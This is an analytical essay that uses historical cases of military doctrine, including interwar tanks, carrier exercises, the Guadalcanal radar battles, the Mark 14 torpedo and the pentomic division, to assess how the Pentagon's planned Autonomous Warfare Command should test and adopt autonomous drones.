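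The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself on that occasion, or that one had killed anyone. Its maker, STM, has said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. Observers on the ground can't see whether a drone's autonomous mode is on, and the wreckage may not show it either. Without the drone's records or its crew's testimony, the claim remains unresolved.

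### Attacks that nobody sees

The evidence from Ukraine has the same problem. Much of what is public consists of videos that units choose to release, and they rarely release failures. When jamming cuts the video, operators lose sight of the last seconds of the flight unless they can watch through another drone. The record is therefore poorest for the attacks in which the software operated with the least human control. Independent reporters can fill some of the gap. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), for example, follows a Ukrainian crew with a German-made drone, but a visit to one crew isn't enough to establish an error rate.

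Even a complete list of hits would leave out the vehicles a weapon correctly spared. Suppose two types of munition have each hit 95 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, but the first flew over 1,000 civilian vehicles and the second over only 10. The first attacked 0.5 per cent of the civilian vehicles it flew over and the second attacked half, so the second was 100 times as likely to attack a civilian vehicle, even though their lists of hits are identical.

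To tell them apart, an army would need a record of every vehicle the software examined and did not attack. A munition that destroys itself on impact destroys that record unless it has already transmitted the data, and the enemy is jamming the link it needs to do so.

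## History: how doctrine adapted to earlier technology

Ukrainian and Russian units are still changing how they use drones, and it is too early to say which of their methods will last. For earlier changes in military technology, historians know what officers believed beforehand, what happened in battle and what changed afterwards. However, knowing the outcome makes it easy to see causes that weren't there.

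### Tanks between the wars

In May 1940 France had more than 3,000 tanks on its north-eastern front, somewhat more than Germany used in its attack. Many had thicker armour than the German tanks, more than half of which were light models. France asked for an armistice less than six weeks after the attack began.

French officers had concluded from the First World War that firepower wins battles. Their doctrine, *methodical battle*, broke an attack into short advances. Infantry moved a kilometre or two behind a barrage, then stopped while the guns caught up, and senior commanders kept each step in time with the others. Most tanks supported the infantry. Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) shows why officers favoured this doctrine. From 1928 French conscripts served for only a year, and an army of reservists seemed more likely to carry out a detailed plan well than to improvise well.

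The Treaty of Versailles left Germany with an army of 100,000 men and no tanks. Its commanders had hundreds of officers study the lessons of the war, and the field manual of 1933 stressed speed, cooperation between arms, and decisions by junior leaders. When Germany formed its first armoured divisions in 1935, it gave them their own infantry, artillery and engineers. It also put radios in nearly all its tanks, so commanders could change the plan during a battle. Many French tanks had no radio, and a French tank commander often had to load and aim the gun as well. German and French tanks therefore differed more than their numbers and armour suggest, but much of the difference came from what each army expected tanks to do.

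On 13 May German infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse at Sedan in small boats while aircraft bombed the defenders. French commanders took all night to arrange a counter-attack, partly because they were waiting for orders. By the time it began the next morning, German tanks were crossing too, and within a week they had reached the Channel.

France had formed its first heavy armoured divisions only a few months before its defeat in 1940, so it had little time to change. Germany had already found faults in its methods during an easier campaign, against Poland in 1939. The army's high command examined that victory unusually closely, collecting critical reports from its units and spending the winter retraining them.

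### Carriers and the Fleet Problems

American admirals of the early 1920s expected battleships to decide a war at sea. Aircraft were supposed to find the enemy and tell the gunners where their shells were landing. No navy had yet fought a battle between aircraft carriers, so the Americans could test other uses for aircraft only in war games and exercises.

*Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (Hone, 2017) traces the US Navy's habit of experimenting to 1893, when a new president of the Naval War College made competitive wargames a core part of the course. The problems had no official solution. In the games of the 1920s, officers noticed that the effect of an air attack depended heavily on how many aircraft arrived together. Joseph Reeves, who went from the college to command the fleet's aircraft in 1925, drilled the crew of the small carrier Langley until the ship could operate about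 40 aircraft instead of roughly a dozen.

The fleet tested such ideas in the Fleet Problems, 21 large exercises at sea between 1923 and 1940. In 1929 the carrier Saratoga left the main force, approached the Panama Canal by night and launched about 70 aircraft. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had wrecked the locks. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, writes that the mock raid alarmed the Navy and led it to build battleships fast enough to accompany carriers. But the umpires also ruled that the enemy had sunk the Saratoga later that day, so both sides of the debate could cite the exercise. Ernest King, captain of the carrier Lexington, used the exercises of 1931 and 1932 to show what carriers could do in task forces of their own. He also organised the Navy's first standing patrol of fighters over the fleet.

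Many senior officers still counted on battleships in 1941. When Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor put most of the Pacific Fleet's battleships out of action that December, the carriers took over a role their crews had already practised.

The exercises were no better than the umpires' guesses about how many bombs would hit, and they couldn't reveal faults in equipment that nobody used. Torpedoes were so expensive that aircrews rarely dropped even practice ones. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the American torpedo bombers scored no hits, and the Japanese shot down nearly all of them (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*). Later tests found twelve major flaws in the aircraft torpedo.

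### Radar off Guadalcanal

American marines landed on the Pacific island of Guadalcanal in August 1942, and over the next four months the American and Japanese navies fought five night battles nearby. Many of the American ships had radar, while the Japanese had almost none. The Japanese still sank four heavy cruisers in the first battle, off Savo Island, and two of the four later battles also went badly for the Americans.

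The US Navy had prepared for a gun battle in daylight and open water, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command. Cox writes that its instructions were for cruisers to avoid night combat unless conditions were favourable, and for destroyers to attack with guns first and save their torpedoes for large ships. The Navy had also cut back realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. The Japanese had practised night attacks for years. They held their gunfire until they had launched torpedoes, then aimed more torpedoes at the flashes of American guns.

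Hone argues that the Americans had enough information but couldn't combine it. Reports from radar, lookouts and other ships all went to the captain, who had to remember them, compare them and decide, often within a minute or two. Overwhelmed captains fought by what they could see from the bridge.

In the third battle, for example, the cruiser Helena detected the Japanese on the night of 12–13 November more than 20 minutes before the shooting began. But Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan was on another cruiser, San Francisco, which had poorer radar, and the U.S. Navy's *Radio over Radar* cites the view that Helena could not keep him up to date. His ships sailed into the Japanese formation, lost their own and fought individually. San Francisco shelled an American cruiser. Callaghan was killed, but his attack kept the Japanese from bombarding the island's airfield that night.

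Commanders sometimes chose not to use their radar. At Cape Esperance in October, Rear Admiral Norman Scott kept one type of search radar switched off because he thought the Japanese could detect its signals. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* finds no conclusive evidence that they could.

Later in November Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered every ship to set up a *Combat Information Center* (CIC), a team that would receive, compare and evaluate all the reports. A single radar contact gives little more than a position. If a sailor plots the contact on a chart and finds that it has moved 1,000 yards a minute later, it is travelling at about 30 knots, too fast for a cargo ship. Others in the room can check whether an American ship should be there and whether a lookout has seen anything in that direction. The team then gives the captain a conclusion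 and can tell him how much evidence supports it.

Nimitz's order described what the centre should do but left each ship to work out how. During the November battle, the executive officer of the destroyer Fletcher, Joseph Wylie, had stood at the door of the radar room, built a mental picture of the fight and told the captain and gunners where to find their targets. Nimitz brought him to Pearl Harbor to help turn this into a standard method, and by late 1943 Wylie was running a school in the combat zone to teach it.

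The Navy also struggled to combine ships that had never trained together, because each admiral taught his own tactics and the fighting left no time to learn them. In April 1943 Nimitz told a board to revise the fleet's cruising instructions. The board went beyond its orders and wrote a common doctrine, PAC-10, which let ships join a new force without a long briefing. The Navy standardised the language of its plans but left commanders free to choose their tactics.

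Results improved. American destroyers won clearly at Vella Gulf in August 1943, and in November Arleigh Burke's destroyers sank three enemy ships at Cape St George without loss. Burke reported that his CICs had performed admirably and that there had never been any confusion.

It is harder to say how much better organisation contributed to this. Before the war, the Navy's weapons experts had dismissed an intelligence report on the long-range Japanese Type 93 torpedo, so American captains often thought they were out of range when they weren't. A well-run CIC couldn't correct that belief, and the Navy learned the torpedo's true range only after capturing intact ones in 1943. Nimitz had also ordered destroyers to switch off a faulty torpedo exploder a few weeks before Vella Gulf. The ships therefore had better torpedoes, better information about the enemy and a better way of handling reports.

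Historians also disagree about how well the Navy adapted. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal* mainly blames the lack of a doctrine for night fighting. Brent Powers argues that the surface fleet at Guadalcanal failed to adapt. Hone replies in effect that the varied tactics that look like confusion were experiments, and that the later doctrine grew out of them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* (2018), a review of his book, describes how the Navy changed over a longer period into an organisation that valued professional education and technology. Hone's account fits 1943 well, but improvising because there is no time to train is not much of an experiment, even if others learn from the result.

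A CIC can also spread a mistake, as the one on the Vincennes did in 1988 with a sailor's false report of a fighter.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with a new torpedo, the Mark 14. Its designers wanted it to run beneath a warship and explode under the keel, where there was no armour. Its Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead when it sensed the magnetic effect of a steel hull or when the torpedo struck something.

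The torpedo suited an older plan for submarines to help battleships fight other battleships. By the 1930s the battle fleet was becoming too fast for submarines to keep up with, and Matthews argues that attacking merchant ships, which became the submarines' main task, didn't require such a risky device. The Navy kept it anyway and told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder so that they would need only one torpedo per target.

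Matthews reports that in the first weeks of the war submarines defending the Philippines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed and tested the torpedo, sent experts to Pearl Harbor in January 1942. During one inspection their leader set a gyroscope backwards, and a submarine officer corrected it. The experts found nothing wrong with the crew's procedures but still blamed the crews in their report. The Navy also removed several captains for supposed incompetence or lack of aggression. Cox thinks some of these removals were justified, though faulty torpedoes must have worsened the captains' results.

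The torpedo had three main faults, and each made the others harder to find.

| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | What exposed it | When the Navy acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | The depth recorder made the same error as the depth control | Shots through fishing nets in June 1942 | August 1942, after 8 months of war |
| Magnetic exploder went off too early | Most tests took place in one magnetic latitude | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | Mid-1943, after about 18 months |
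| Firing pin jammed on a square hit | The torpedo became faster after tests of the pin | Shots at a cliff and at steel plates, and warheads dropped on steel | Autumn 1943, after about 21 months |

While the torpedoes ran too deep, they often passed so far below the target that the magnetic exploder couldn't work at all. Once crews corrected the depth, the torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field at the side and some exploded before reaching it. When Nimitz had the magnetic part switched off, more torpedoes struck the hull, and it became clear how many failed to explode. (Cox dates that order to 24 June 1943, and the Bureau's history to 24 July.)

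The depth fault lasted so long because of how the Bureau had checked the torpedo's depth. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Bureau's official history, explains that the depth control and the recorder both relied on water pressure, and both sat where the pressure differed from that at the torpedo's true depth. The two instruments therefore agreed even though both were wrong, as two copies of the same recognition software could. When shots through nets indicated a different depth, the testers trusted the recorder. Practice torpedoes also had lighter heads than real ones, and crews set them to pass under the target to avoid damage, so nobody asked how far under they went.

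One warning came in 1938, when a destroyer unit found that half its torpedoes had failed in an exercise. Many came up with mud on their noses from the seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator concluded that the crews had mishandled them.

The magnetic exploder was tested even less. The Bureau's history states that the first shot in 1926 sank an old submarine, and that no destructive test followed before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, which is more favorable to the Bureau, describes two shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. One success in two shots is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. Secrecy added to the problem, because the crews who would use the exploder didn't know it existed until the summer of 1941.

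In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, improvised the first test that changed anyone's mind. He had 500 feet of net moored near the town of Albany, and according to HistoryNet, his men fitted a torpedo with a practice head that weighed as much as the warhead. When the torpedo ran too deep, the Bureau objected that the weight distribution was wrong, so Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. According to the Naval Submarine League, Lockwood risked his career by testing the weapon without specific approval.

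The faulty firing pin became apparent in July 1943, when the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese oil tanker. The crew claimed 12 hits, but no torpedo exploded after the first two salvos. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor. Tests there and in Chesapeake Bay showed that a square hit pressed the firing pin so hard against its guides that it moved too slowly to set off the warhead. Glancing hits often worked, so the captains who aimed best were the most likely to get duds. Lighter pins solved the problem.

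The Bureau had some excuse for doubting the complaints. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others in the same waters reported fewer than 10 per cent. A report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command in mid-1943 listed only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots. German submarines had also had trouble with depth control and magnetic exploders early in the war. *Damn the torpedoes*, an academic study, even calls the commanders' denial inevitable.

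That seems too generous. Lockwood's test needed a net and one torpedo, and the Bureau could have run it in January 1942. The Bureau's attitude also made the evidence less reliable. Cox writes that some captains switched off the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Reports like these made the weapon look better than it was and would have misled even an open-minded investigator.

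In 1943 the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, rebuked his staff and the torpedo station for failing to do tests they could have done years earlier. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions. By early 1944 the Mark 14 was reliable.

### The pentomic division

The torpedo worked less well than the doctrine assumed. In the 1950s the US Army wrote a doctrine for equipment it mostly didn't have.

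Army planners expected nuclear weapons to be used on the battlefield, where a division bunched together would be an easy target. From 1956 the Army replaced the three regiments of its infantry divisions with five smaller "battle groups", which gave the *pentomic* division its name. The groups would spread out so that one bomb couldn't destroy them all, come together quickly to attack, and scatter again before the enemy could respond.

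The Army's pentomic division needed radios that worked reliably over long distances, armoured vehicles to move troops quickly, and sensors that could find distant targets. Andrew Bacevich's history, *The Pentomic Era* (1986), describes how far the Army was from having this equipment. The division was also less able to sustain combat in a conventional war, and a commander with five battle groups had more to control and fewer headquarters to help. The Army began to replace the design in 1962.

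The Army's leaders had a political reason for the change, since President Eisenhower was spending on nuclear weapons and cutting the Army. A division that looked ready for nuclear war helped to justify the Army's budget. Dispersing under the threat of precise and powerful weapons was sensible in itself, and both armies in Ukraine now do it. But the planners set up the units before finding out whether their communications could keep them coordinated.

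### What makes armed forces change?

Political scientists differ on who drives changes in doctrine. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argues that armed forces left to themselves prefer familiar methods, and that big changes come when civilian leaders fear a threat and step in, often with help from a dissenting officer. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives most of the credit in peacetime to senior officers who win an internal debate about how the next war will be fought, then create careers in which younger officers can rise by practising the new methods. Stephen Biddle examines why armies win battles in *Military Power* (2004), and finds that how forces are used, including their cover, dispersal and cooperation between arms, explains more than the quality or quantity of their equipment.

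| Case | Civilian intervention (Posen) | Careers and debate (Rosen) | Methods over equipment (Biddle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Mixed: Hitler backed armour, but officers had done much of the thinking before 1933 | Fits Germany fairly well | Fits well |
| Carriers | Some: Congress required aviators to command carriers | Fits well | Fits partly, since the aircraft also improved |
| Radar and the CIC | Little | Little: it took months, too fast for new careers to matter | Fits well, with better torpedoes as a rival explanation |
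| Mark 14 | Little | Careers delayed the repair | Fits badly: the pin needed replacing |
| Pentomic division | Strong, and the result was poor | Senior officers promoted it, and the result was poor | Fits: the methods needed equipment the Army lacked |

It is hard to separate Posen's explanation from Rosen's in the case of carriers. Under the 1926 law on aviators, King became eligible to command a carrier by learning to fly in his late forties. This could support Rosen's explanation, because it was a new career path, or Posen's, because Congress made it law. The case of French tanks is a problem for Posen's explanation, because Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) argues that civilian politicians helped to cause the defensive doctrine when they cut conscription to one year.

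The Mark 14 torpedo is the best evidence against reading Biddle to mean that training can make up for any fault in a weapon. Submarine captains partly worked around the problem by aiming for glancing hits, but no amount of training could make a jammed firing pin strike. Biddle writes mostly about land battles between armies whose weapons work. His argument gives reason to doubt that drones will make training unnecessary, but it doesn't justify neglecting to test them.

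All five cases are famous because of how they ended, so they are a biased sample. Suppose 40 armed forces adopt a bold new doctrine and 10 of them win great victories. A historian who studies only those 10 will find boldness in every one, and may recommend a policy that failed three times out of four. If the French had driven the Germans back across the Meuse on 14 May, historians might now cite German doctrine as an example of recklessness.

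The pentomic division had a civilian push, a determined chief of staff and a theory of future war, and it still failed. Those conditions may help an armed force to change, but they don't make the change a good one. In the other cases, armed forces most often separated good ideas from bad ones through a test that could embarrass somebody important, such as Lockwood's net test or a Fleet Problem in which an admiral lost.

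### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon is now attempting a change of this kind. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered work on drones and robots under a four-star officer. Owen West, a former marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the effort to create the command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes Hegseth's view that the lesson of Ukraine is to build a system that can adapt, instead of betting on one type of drone.

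Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that gives the mission and a timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to help the armed forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It is also to win the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs.

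| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces, including instructions on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about special powers over purchasing and personnel |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congressional support for AUTOWARCOM is uncertain. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar four-star command (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the annual defence bill was doubtful. The start-up money was supposed to come from a separate budget bill, which Myers (2026) described as in doubt in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous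 command*. Defense Daily later reported that such a bill seemed to have reached a dead end.

The Pentagon may not need a new law to create the command. The National Law Review points out that existing law lets the president create it and notify Congress within 60 days, though Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires a new law. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers might require legislation. The memo states that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

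Supporters think a single command would speed up adoption and standardise how the services use robots. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* expect it to duplicate existing offices and keep seeking more money and responsibility. One predicts it would act as a "sales team" for robots.

Judging by the earlier cases, the plan gets several things right. It has strong civilian backing, and the instructions on careers matter because officers who specialise in robots need a path to senior rank. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promise that the Pentagon will decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and combat. They also want commanders in different regions to choose their own mix of systems, which would preserve some of the variety that Hone values.

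The plan is weaker on who does the testing. The Senate version would give the command its own authority over operational tests, along with dedicated careers and a budget line. The Bureau of Ordnance was in a similar position when it designed the Mark 14 torpedo, tested it and judged the complaints about it. Putting operators in charge would help, because they suffer when a weapon fails. But the command exists to spread autonomous weapons, and it would also have to report when one isn't ready. It would be safer to have an outside body run some of the tests.

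The timetable also carries some of the pentomic risk. According to the National Law Review, the Army has ordered new autonomous formations and wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles in service by fiscal year 2028. If the software isn't good enough by then, the Army will have units whose methods depend on inadequate software. The October letter promises that nobody will declare systems ready on paper, but it sets no date for operational tests.

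An exercise that reveals such gaps helps only if someone acts on the result. In the spring of 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers trained in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, and the operators outperformed the Americans, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*. The Army later decided to phase out a specialised drone unit that was less than a year old. That isn't an obvious response to the exercise, though there may be good reasons for it.

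### The longbow

Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army beat armoured French knights with the longbow, which he called a "new technology". The comparison appeals to people who worry about cost. Tugendhat also uses it in *Building resilience*, noting that American Patriot interceptors cost about $4 million each, while the Iranian drones they shoot down cost $20,000 to $50,000. Each interceptor therefore costs roughly 80 to 200 times as much as the drone it shoots down.

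The comparison is historically weak. The longbow wasn't new at Agincourt in 1415, since English archers had used it to beat the French at Crécy in 1346. The bow was cheap, but an archer needed years of practice to draw it, and English kings had ordered men to practise regularly. Tugendhat mentions this training, as well as the mud that slowed the French as they crossed a narrow field under fire. The French also attacked so closely packed that many had little room to fight. Vincent adds that France eventually won the war.

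A more accurate reading of Agincourt would support Biddle. The English won with an old weapon, a trained force and a good position. That supports spending on drone crews and their methods more than it supports buying drones quickly, and it is consistent with the large gap between skilled and unskilled crews in Ukraine. The argument about cost doesn't depend on Agincourt.

### Where the comparison with earlier devices breaks down

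Tank crews, pilots and submarine captains chose the targets for all of these earlier devices, so an armed force could change its methods by retraining people. The nearest precedent for an autonomous weapon is the Mark 6 exploder, which sensed a ship's magnetic signature and detonated automatically. It worked where its makers had tested it but failed in other parts of the world, much as recognition software fails in new places. However, a captain had already chosen the ship, and those failures came from natural variation in the earth's magnetic field rather than from enemy deception.

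Captains also worked around faulty torpedoes by setting them to run shallower, firing them at an angle to the target or disconnecting the magnetic part of the exploder. A crew can narrow the area and time limits of an autonomous munition, but it can't see why the recogniser mistakes one vehicle for another or repair the fault.

According to Hone, the Navy learned quickly because each ship organised its information centre differently and the best ideas spread. A fleet of identical machines lacks this variety unless someone creates it, for example by giving units different versions and comparing the results.

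The submarine crews who suffered from the Mark 14 torpedo's failures could at least see them. A tanker that should have sunk was still afloat, and the Tinosa's captain had an unused torpedo to bring back for examination. An autonomous munition that destroys an ambulance leaves its owner no such sign of failure. The people with the best reason to complain are dead or on the other side, and headquarters is unlikely to believe their account over the software's output.

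King pressed for the attack on Guadalcanal partly because he believed his officers would learn faster in battle than the Japanese. They did, and the people harmed as they learned were largely sailors of the two navies. West and Strasiser also list combat among ways to find out which systems deserve more money. If those systems choose their own targets, learning in combat will harm some civilians and medics, which is a strong reason to learn as much as possible on a test range first.
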